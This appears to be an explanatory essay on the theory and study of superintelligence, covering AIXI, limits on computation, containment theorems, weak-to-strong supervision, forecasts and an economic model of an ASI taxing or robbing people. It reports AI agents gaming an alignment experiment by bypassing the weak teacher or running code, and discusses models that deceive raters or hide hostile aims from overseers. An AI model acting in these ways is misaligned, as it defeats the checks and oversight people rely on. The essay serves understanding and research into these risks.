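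Another construction, the "dogmatic prior", gives the agent a misleading initial belief instead of rigging the test. Suppose an agent starts out strongly believing that the world will behave normally as long as it follows some fixed routine, but will never reward it again once it departs from that routine. The agent will stick to the routine unless the routine yields almost no reward. It will never discover its mistake, because the world it fears and the real world look identical while it follows the routine, and it doesn't see what other actions would have brought. A weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because the actual weather can be observed whatever the forecast was.

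An agent that is perfect by one machine's standard can therefore score close to the minimum by another's, and any routine a computer can carry out is almost perfectly intelligent by some machine's standard. Leike and Hutter note that the routine could be to do nothing.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in these proofs are unnatural, but nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. Another proposal accepts only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard. This test may also exclude few machines, since one that keeps an agent following a routine unless the routine yields a reward below 0.001 needs at most ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

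No agent outperforms another in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter prove this by showing that, for any agent, one can write an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rival. Any ranking of agents by intelligence therefore depends on how the environments are weighted.

This makes a reply from Genewein and colleagues more attractive. They suggest restricting the tasks to those of current and future human interest, or giving those tasks more weight. Worlds built to punish one particular agent would then be excluded or count for very little, and one agent could be better at everything that remained. A strict limit would invalidate many of the theory's proofs, while weighting would do less damage to the theory. Both options require someone to decide what interests humans, and the formula was attractive because it seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

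### AIXI, the top of the scale

The agent with the maximum score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, before the score existed. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more probability by the same 2<sup>−K</sup> rule. It updates these probabilities as it receives observations. Before each action, it considers all possible future actions and responses, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because trying something new is worthwhile whenever what it learns is likely to raise later rewards.

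No computer can run this procedure. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires knowing which programs run forever without producing it, and Turing proved that there is no general method for determining this. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) called AIXI more a theory than an algorithm, but still thought it "limit-computable", meaning that a program could keep producing provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one.

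Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, meaning that no program can make a series of guesses that always settles on the action AIXI would choose. One obstacle is that when two actions are equally good, the agent can take either but may never be able to establish that they are equal. Another is that AIXI's definition of value assumes the agent will survive for ever. Leike and Hutter removed both obstacles by changing that definition and accepting any action within a small margin of the best. The resulting agent is limit-computable, though nobody could tell when its program had run for long enough.

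AIXI sets an upper limit on learning. Averaged over all computable environments with these weights, no method of prediction makes fewer mistakes. Even a perfect reasoner must therefore collect evidence, and it can still come to harm. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note every time until the thirteenth, when any intelligent player says "Yes" again and the stranger shoots them. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

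The ceiling applies to average performance, so other agents can do better at particular tasks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start with considerable knowledge of Earth perform better on Earth. Genewein and colleagues answer that AIXI is a method of learning, so a fair comparison with a trained model would give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a given set of tests. AIXI is certain to perform better only as the range of tasks becomes very broad.

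The theory is much less useful to engineers, because the score ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter left this out deliberately, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But keeping computation manageable is most of the problem for anyone who has to build a system. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not translate directly into instructions for building a combustion engine.

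Recent work has tried to connect the theory to existing systems. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a huge model to predict text can be seen as a limited version of AIXI's universal predictor, since good prediction and good compression are equivalent. They also cite results from 2023 and 2026 which suggest that prediction could provide most of AIXI's capabilities, with planning added to it. If so, current methods might reach ASI without meeting a theoretical barrier. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The arguments also assume a large enough model and a powerful enough training method, which may be what current systems lack.

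Other work addresses flaws in AIXI itself. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot represent a world that contains itself or another agent of its kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of an environment they share with others. It also confirms that a bad choice of starting probabilities can keep AIXI from ever learning to act well, and says that better exploration can ease the problem. But thorough exploration is dangerous. One modified agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful.

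*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's reward signal with other kinds of goals. Some of AIXI's hypotheses describe environments that may stop responding, and the paper examines what happens if the agent treats this as a chance of death. A machine that pursued its own goals would need a theory of this kind. None of these papers makes AIXI practical to build.

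### Limits on any intelligence

Even a machine at the top of the scale would have limits, some of them set by physics. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could store at most about 10<sup>31</sup> bits and perform at most about 10<sup>51</sup> operations a second. That speed is 10<sup>34</sup> times Bostrom's higher estimate for the human brain. Nobody could build a computer that came close, since it would have to use its entire mass as energy. Still, these limits are too high to stop AI from improving beyond human level.

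*Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) explains that a computer's size and energy limit its memory, and that a black hole should reach this limit. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) observes that even a process that brought in new matter at the speed of light could grow only with the cube of time in the long run. Exponential growth in computing power must therefore end eventually, though possibly not for a very long time.

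Physics also limits brute-force search. According to *Natural Intelligence* (2025), the universe can have performed no more than 10<sup>120</sup> operations so far. Four hundred yes-or-no choices have more combinations than that, so even a computer made of the whole universe could not have tried them all. A superintelligence would therefore need shortcuts, as people do.

Complexity theory studies which problems have shortcuts, and many of its limits are assumptions that nobody has proved. An important one fell in October 2026. The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps, for some constant c above zero. An AI system at OpenAI disproved it, and Anthropic then released a paper of its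 own, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The new method's running time is governed by:

2<sup>O(n log log n / √(log n))</sup>

The exponent now grows only slightly more slowly than n. Leaving aside the unknown constant, the factor that multiplies n falls from about 0.7 for a million variables to about 0.36 for 10<sup>100</sup>. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, rightly notes that the result neither shows that P equals NP (roughly, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) nor gives a practical shortcut for every hard problem. But researchers had derived many other limits from the hypothesis, including some on finding groups of mutually connected points in a network, and those now need another basis. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence could not do something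 because the problem is too complex should check whether the limit has been proved or only conjectured.

Proved limits are also less restrictive than they seem. Genewein and colleagues point out that results in complexity theory often describe the worst case, while approximate solutions to ordinary cases may take little computation. For example, no machine can decide for every program whether it will stop, but programmers can usually tell for the programs they write.

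The non-mathematical limits that Genewein and colleagues list may matter sooner. An experiment on a living organism can go no faster than the organism's biology, unless someone can simulate it accurately. Building things takes time and materials, and measurements have finite precision. A superintelligence that designed a drug against ageing in an afternoon might still have to wait decades to find out whether it worked. Genewein and colleagues concede, however, that their list does not settle whether ASI could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

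### Where superintelligence would fall on the scale

The universal intelligence score gives a continuum with AIXI at the upper end, but no point on it marks the start of superintelligence. Legg and Hutter call only AIXI "super intelligent", and AIXI cannot exist. They also do not know where a human would fall on the continuum. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people.

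The tasks that people care about may also have little effect on an agent's universal intelligence score. If the shortest description of chess and an opponent took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most about 10<sup>−301</sup> to the score. A large difference in ability at human tasks could therefore change the score only minutely.

Genewein and colleagues treat the continuum as a reason not to draw exact lines. They need only the idea that ASI would score much higher than AGI, which seems sufficient for a study of how AI might develop. Some researchers do without a measure of intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that recent models of AI improving itself often track how efficiently AI uses computing power. This avoids the measurement problem, but Ord says these models really describe an explosion of labour.

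A government agency could not calculate a model's score, because K is incomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating it by generating random programs, using them as environments, and weighting the results by program length. A tester who instead ran the programs from shortest to longest would have to wipe the agent's memory between trials so that it could not learn the order. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) pursues the idea and warns that building a practical test is "not straightforward". The agency would also have to choose a reference machine, and a company that disliked its result could propose another that ranked its model differently. Even an undisputed score would mostly reflect performance in very simple environments, and would not show whether the model could design a pathogen or run a laboratory.

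## How researchers study a system that does not yet exist

No superintelligence exists to test, so researchers have to study indirectly how one would behave and whether people could control it. Some prove theorems that hold for every computer program. Others experiment on weaker systems, ask experts for forecasts or adapt models from economics. Research can be scientific before anyone has observed its subject. Physicists worked out many properties of black holes decades before astronomers found one, but they relied on a theory of gravity that had already passed other tests. No theory of intelligence has a record like that, and even AIXI, a mathematical theory of intelligence, describes an agent that nobody can build.

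### Theorems about every program

The best-known theorem in this field concerns safety checks. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) treat a superintelligent machine as a program that processes data about the state of the world and acts on the result. They call it containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm checker, a procedure that correctly determines, in finite time, whether running any given program on any given input would harm people.

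Their proof starts from the halting problem, Turing's result that no procedure can tell for every program and input whether the program eventually stops. (If there were one, somebody could write a program that consulted it about itself and then did the opposite.) The rest takes four steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a second program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something known to harm people. Running T harms nobody, because it is only a calculation with no connection to the outside world.
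3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and only then.
4. A harm checker applied to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops. No procedure can do that for every T and I, so no perfect harm checker can exist.

The proof is valid but covers less than the paper's title suggests. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, traces the core of the proof to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The response objects that engineers need to check particular programs, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

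One of the paper's own examples now supports this objection. An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), compares containment to identifying "busy beavers", the very simple machines that write the most symbols for their size before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. In 2016 the case of machines with five internal states was still open because researchers had been unable to analyse about 40 of them. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

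CSER's objection needs a qualification because HaltHarm is a particular program, and only its input varies. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could likewise run any program it received. No procedure can predict the outcome for every input to such a machine. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It also notes that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but people choose which ones for reasons that others can often understand.

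The proof also depends on its definition of containment, which requires a controller to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. It does not apply to a controller that sometimes blocks harmless actions, and in the extreme case such a controller could block everything. The proof therefore rules out only perfect safety with no loss of usefulness.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a controller of this more cautious kind. The model must be guaranteed to stop. A second program, the judge, inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. An agent that runs a model in a loop might never stop, so it also needs a counter that forces it to. They also consider checking every possible input in advance, but an input of only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has some 10<sup>301</sup>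 possible values. The judge avoids that search, but Melo and colleagues admit that writing it is the main practical difficulty. For a superintelligence it may be nearly the whole difficulty, since the judge would have to recognise harm in plans that no person understands.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that a safety certificate for a fixed system may no longer hold once the system rewrites itself. No algorithm can determine in general whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system would be narrow. The theorem again rules out only a general procedure, so designers could still permit only those rewrites that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita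 says restrictions like this sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, which seems right.

These theorems do not establish how often an imperfect check would fail. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. In the 2016 version they also point out that people run billions of programs without proof that, for example, opening a phone app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that this everyday confidence carries over to superintelligence, but computability theory cannot settle whether it does.

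### Weak models that supervise strong ones

Developers mostly steer today's models with human ratings, which works when the raters can tell good answers from bad. This method might fail with a superhuman model that wrote a million lines of code nobody could follow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a version of this problem using existing models. They had a weak model supervise a much stronger one, as an analogy for humans supervising a superhuman model.

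They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. A large model, the student, learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

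If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but almost none of it with the weakest supervisors. Results were worst in reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several chatbot answers people prefer, and students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. This task was the closest to how companies align their models, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman systems.

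The proposed explanation for why a student can outperform its supervisor is that the student already has the relevant knowledge from its initial training on text, and the weak labels only show it which task to perform. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, which fits this explanation. One technique builds on it by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers even when they contradict the labels. This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student. The technique helps when the student knows better than the supervisor, but a supervisor of a superintelligence would have no easy way to find out whether it did.

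Later work has helped explain the effect, but its limits remain. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, supports the view that weak labels draw out knowledge from earlier training. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained on weak labels still perform worse than properly supervised ones, and that confident wrong labels do far more damage when new data differ from the training data. It proposes a method meant to learn which labels to trust. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that people supervising a superhuman model may face material that is unfamiliar as well as difficult.

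A follow-up experiment had AI systems do the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The improvement is very large, though the comparison is not quite even because the agents worked 800 hours in total, more than twice what two people could work in a week without sleeping.

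The new methods did not all transfer. The best one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best made coding results worse. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says that applying one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems improved results by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Some agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer, and on a coding task another ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

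They could do this, and score everything else, because they had the correct answers. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that held those answers, but no such server would exist for a superintelligence's judgements. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study in which AI worked on ten known faults, similarly acknowledges that its results cover problems that existing tests can measure and may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

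Burns and colleagues named two ways in which the analogy may fail. GPT-4 had read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, but a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman performance to learn from. A superhuman model would also understand very well how people judge things, including where they go wrong, and might learn to produce whatever a human rater would approve. By contrast, GPT-4 had little practice at predicting the errors of a tiny language model. A third difference is that the students in these experiments had no aims that gave them a reason to mislead their supervisors, whereas much of the worry about superintelligence is that it might have such aims.

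Mathematics may now offer a closer stand-in for superintelligence. AI systems produce proofs that few people can follow, and proof-checking software can establish whether they are correct. Researchers could train a system on ordinary mathematicians' opinions of its informal arguments, then use the software to see how far those opinions had misled it. The supervisors' errors would then be human ones, but the experiment would only cover a field where answers can be checked unusually reliably.

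### Asking the experts

Surveys are the most direct method and probably the least reliable. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked by what year it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They then asked how likely it was that, once such a system existed, a machine would "greatly" surpass "every human in most professions" within two years, and within thirty.

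| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence within 2 years after (median) | Within 30 years after (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
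| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

The headline figure of a 75% chance within thirty years depends heavily on who answered. People who had attended conferences on AGI supplied 42% of the replies and gave by far the highest estimate. Of the 100 most-cited researchers, only 29 replied, and their estimate was 50%. The question also defined superintelligence less strictly than Bostrom does, since it referred to "most professions" rather than virtually all domains of interest. The paper presents the figures for catastrophe under the heading of superintelligence, but the question that produced them asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence.

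The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. About 18% of respondents said that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, but only 4% answered "never" when asked when the chance of it existing would reach 50%.

In recent years, forecasters who revisited the question have moved their expected date for human-level AI closer, though they say less about superintelligence. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. Their previous survey, a year earlier, had given 2060. Thompson also cites Metaculus, a website where forecasters build a public record of their accuracy. In 2020 its users expected the first general AI in 2043, and by June 2025 they expected it in 2033. Both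 forecasts predate the mathematical proofs of 2026, which may well have changed opinion again.

Wording can matter more than any of these shifts. When Grace and colleagues asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. That was 69 years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task. A machine that could outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so respondents seem to have pictured something different when they read about occupations instead of tasks. Forecasts for superintelligence, which is harder to picture than either, could easily vary as much with wording.

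Past predictions about AI have been poor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Experts have also erred in the other direction. At a 2006 conference with many prominent AI researchers, 41% of those polled said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years.

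Some answers in the Müller and Bostrom survey can already be roughly checked. Respondents chose the research approaches they thought would contribute most. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by two other approaches based on the mind or brain. Artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the combination behind today's leading systems, came fourth, fifth and sixth. Although more than a third of respondents picked each of these three, the ranking suggests that even well-informed people had only a loose idea of how the field would develop over the following decade. The date forecasts are harder to check. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, so its absence that year is consistent with the forecast.

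### An economic model of theft and trade

Economists can ask what a superintelligence would do if it pursued its goals efficiently, whatever those goals were. Thompson models an ASI that cares nothing for people but wants something they own, such as zinc, which it can buy or steal. He then makes the situation worse for humanity in stages.

In the first case, people can still punish the ASI for theft, for example by cutting off its electricity. If they would lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft, the threat is credible and the ASI trades. Next, Thompson supposes that the ASI is too strong to punish but has rivals, and that people can move to a rival's territory. An ASI that takes everything now will have less to take later, so it may prefer to take only part. In the third case, people cannot leave, but robbing them still destroys their reason to produce. The ASI then behaves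 like a dictator who taxes the population instead of looting it.

The same condition governs skimming and taxing. Let S be what the ASI gains by taking everything once, s what it can take in each later period after doing so, and T what it collects per period from a moderate tax. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value that it places today on one unit in the next period. It prefers taxation if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

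If an ASI can either seize 100 tonnes now and 20 tonnes a year afterwards, or collect 60 tonnes in tax every year, taxation is at least as good whenever its discount factor δ is 0.5 or more. Thompson expects an ASI to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers favour making AI short-sighted to discourage power-seeking, but he adds that this could therefore backfire.

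In the last case the ASI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. A sufficiently patient ASI would then pay in advance for zinc that people have not yet produced. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the ASI, they cannot leave, and the ASI is impatient.

The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on people remaining useful. In the example above, suppose the ASI could seize the mines and run them with robots that also produced 60 tonnes a year. Then s equals T, and the condition requires δ to be at least 1. The model does not allow this, so no amount of patience would protect anyone. If anything, a patient ASI would be more willing to spend years building the robots.

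Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. An ASI might leave zinc to people so it could use its computing power for harder problems. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on, or that the stronger party has no better use for the land and energy that keep the weaker one alive. For example, horses were still cheaper than tractors for some farm jobs long after most farmers had stopped keeping horses.

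The paper also uses "catastrophe" narrowly. Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the taxation case, in which a patient owner would provide food and health care to keep output high. Many of the writers he is answering would count permanent subjection as a catastrophe in itself. The model is most useful for showing that the claim "a misaligned superintelligence would destroy us" depends on whether people would have anything left to offer, as well as on the system's power and indifference.

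### Evidence that intelligence cannot supply

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski describe a limit on what a machine could work out, whereas forecasts about superintelligence often assume that a sufficiently intelligent one could work out almost anything. Some problems come from missing data, and more data of the same kind do not help. For example, a patient who receives treatment A never reveals what treatment B would have done, and a larger trial only adds patients who each reveal one outcome.

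Their clearest example is an American election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. With no information about the people who did not respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that, after some adjustment, respondents resemble nonrespondents. A superintelligence with only the poll data would face the same range. It could narrow the range by making an assumption, but no amount of reasoning about the responses would show that the assumption was true.

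This part of the argument is arithmetic and applies to any mind. A machine could still outperform people, who face the same limit. A superintelligence might also find different data, such as voting records or a follow-up survey that people answered, and Dominitz and Manski agree that new kinds of data can solve the problem. They also predict that AI of the current type will be no better than people at choosing credible assumptions. This is an empirical claim, and weaker than the arithmetic. They base it largely on published machine-learning methods, which mostly fill gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, and they allow that some new form of AI might do better.

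The same difficulty affects research on superintelligence. Dominitz and Manski classify extrapolation from one population to another as a missing-data problem, and every experiment that uses GPT-2 in place of a person requires this extrapolation. Repeating such an experiment with a thousand more pairs of models would make the result more precise but would not show that it applies to people and a superintelligence.

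### Which claims anyone could test

Critics can fairly ask whether this research is science. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation, and some claims about superintelligence seem to rule out nothing. Researchers can treat a model's misbehavior as a warning and its good behavior as a sign that it may be concealing its aims. If superintelligence has not arrived by the predicted date, the forecaster can move the date. Gumbau Mezquita proves that any limited checking scheme that accepts correct evidence can certify some self-modifying system as safe at every stage even though the system remains unsafe.

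The usual reply is that few researchers rely only on claims about the finished machine. They also make conditional claims about what would happen under stated assumptions, and intermediate claims about systems that exist or soon will. Either kind can fail. For example, an attempt to use an automated researcher's method on Claude Sonnet 4 failed, and Anthropic published the result. A theorem needs no experiment, but people can check whether its assumptions describe a machine that anyone would build.

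| Claim | What would count against it | When people could check |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models can learn more from weak supervisors than the supervisors know | Students that only match their supervisors | Now |
| Oversight methods that work on small models also work on large ones | Failed transfers | Now |
| Current AI is no better than people at choosing assumptions about missing data | An AI whose assumptions prove more accurate once somebody collects the missing answers | Now |
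| Superintelligence will follow human-level AI within thirty years | Thirty years without it | After human-level AI arrives |
| A patient ASI would tax people, not replace them | A patient system that replaces them when it can | When machines can run mines and factories alone |
| A system that passes every possible test still has hostile aims, and will never act on them | Nothing | Never |
| A country that built superintelligence first would have lost to a rival if it had waited | Nothing conclusive, since nobody can observe the alternative | Never directly |

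The reply works for the first three claims, where researchers have made the most progress. It works less well for the two in the middle, because the tests may come too late to be useful. A government that waited to see whether a powerful ASI taxed people or replaced them would be experimenting on its own population. Intermediate evidence, such as how quickly machines are taking over each stage of mining, can help, but someone still has to judge how far to extrapolate from it.

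The last two claims are untestable for different reasons. Hostile aims that never affect anything a system does would make no practical difference, so policymakers can ignore them. They do have to consider the claim about the rival, because it is a common reason for entering a race. Intelligence reports on the rival's laboratories could make that claim more or less plausible beforehand. But if the country built its machine and survived, no one could observe what would have happened if it had waited.

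## Whether AI will go far beyond human level

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it goes wrong:

1. Equivalence: before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Extension: if there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after.
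3. Amplification: if that happens, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Superintelligence here means a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept every premise without expecting superintelligence before 2150.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. If human-level AI turned out to be impossible, that would not count as a defeater, and the equivalence premise would be false.

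Chalmers shows that the argument works without a single scale of intelligence, which may not exist. It requires a self-amplifying ability, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at building systems with still more, and it requires other abilities people care about to rise with that one. Programming might be the self-amplifying ability, and scientific reasoning might rise with it. Chalmers calls it an open question how many abilities would rise this way, and finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would than the ability to be happy.

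### Reaching human level

Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence, the claim that AI will reach human level. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be a human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster.

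Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build devices that use them too. John Searle's objection that a simulated brain might have no real mind doesn't affect a definition based on performance. Human-level AI could still be out of reach if something non-physical influences the brain, or if evolution needed enormous luck. Chalmers sees little evidence for a non-physical influence but does not regard the matter as settled.

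In 2010 Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise. The best evidence that AI can reach human level now comes from existing AI systems. Even so, Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current approach is not enough for AGI. Developers train a large neural network on human data, tune it, then freeze it. The resulting system does not keep learning from experience, has limited working memory and still struggles to make reliable decisions in interactive settings. Many researchers are working on these gaps. Human brains have all of these abilities, so solutions exist, but a few more years of engineering may not be enough to find them.

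### Passing the best humans

Whether human-level AI leads to more intelligent AI depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately would not produce a more intelligent mind either, although the simulated mind could run faster. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The first human-level AI therefore looks more likely to come from an extendible method than it did in 2010, when brain simulation was still a serious candidate.

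The main reason to doubt that AI will go far beyond human level is what Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier". Systems that learn mostly from human writing may be confined to human concepts. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reach general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, a single AI might far exceed people in speed and memory but not in its ability to form new ideas.

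AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, because it became superhuman by playing against itself. But it had a perfect simulator, since the rules of chess fully describe the game. New physical concepts have to pass tests in the real world, which are slow. The mathematical results of 2026 are also only partial evidence against the barrier, because many of them settle questions that people had already posed in terms of existing human concepts.

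### Four pathways and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could all be under way at once. The simplest is scaling, or using more computing power, larger models and more data. Computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year and investment in hardware by about 2.5 times. Algorithms have improved enough to need only about a third as much computation each year for the same result. Together these give:

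1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold growth a year in effective compute, or computing power adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. They call the estimate conservative, since the algorithmic gain is sixfold a year by some recent estimates, but warn that each factor is uncertain.

If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would be ten billion times larger after ten years. Investment almost certainly cannot grow fast enough for that long. It would have to grow 2.5 times a year, which would take annual spending from $100 billion to roughly $950 trillion in a decade, several times the output of the whole world economy. Even if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of a given job to a quarter or less each year. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost at most about $250,000 in six years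 and just under $1,000 in ten.

These figures are better evidence that today's abilities will become cheap than that new ones will appear. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth yields only one step a year. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues say that either could happen, or anything in between. But they find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to ASI, even if none was a genius.

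A second pathway is a new paradigm, such as hardware that works more like neurons. Nobody can forecast when one will arrive, but researchers would probably search harder for one if scaling stalled. A third is superintelligence emerging from a large collective of AI agents, such as a fully automated corporation. Its chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. But human groups benefit from the variety of their members, and it is unclear whether copies of one model can provide such variety.

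The fourth pathway is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI can design better algorithms and chips, or produce better training data, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. A group of AIs can also specialise and use the resources this saves to expand. Genewein and colleagues compare this to specialisation in human society, where Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food.

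They also list seven frictions that might slow or stop progress, with possible remedies for each. The frictions threaten different parts of Chalmers's argument:

| Friction | What might counter it | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations and data that AI generates | Extension |
| Money, chips and energy cannot keep pace | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction | Amplification |
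| Neural networks of the present kind are not enough | New paradigms, which AI may help to find | Equivalence |
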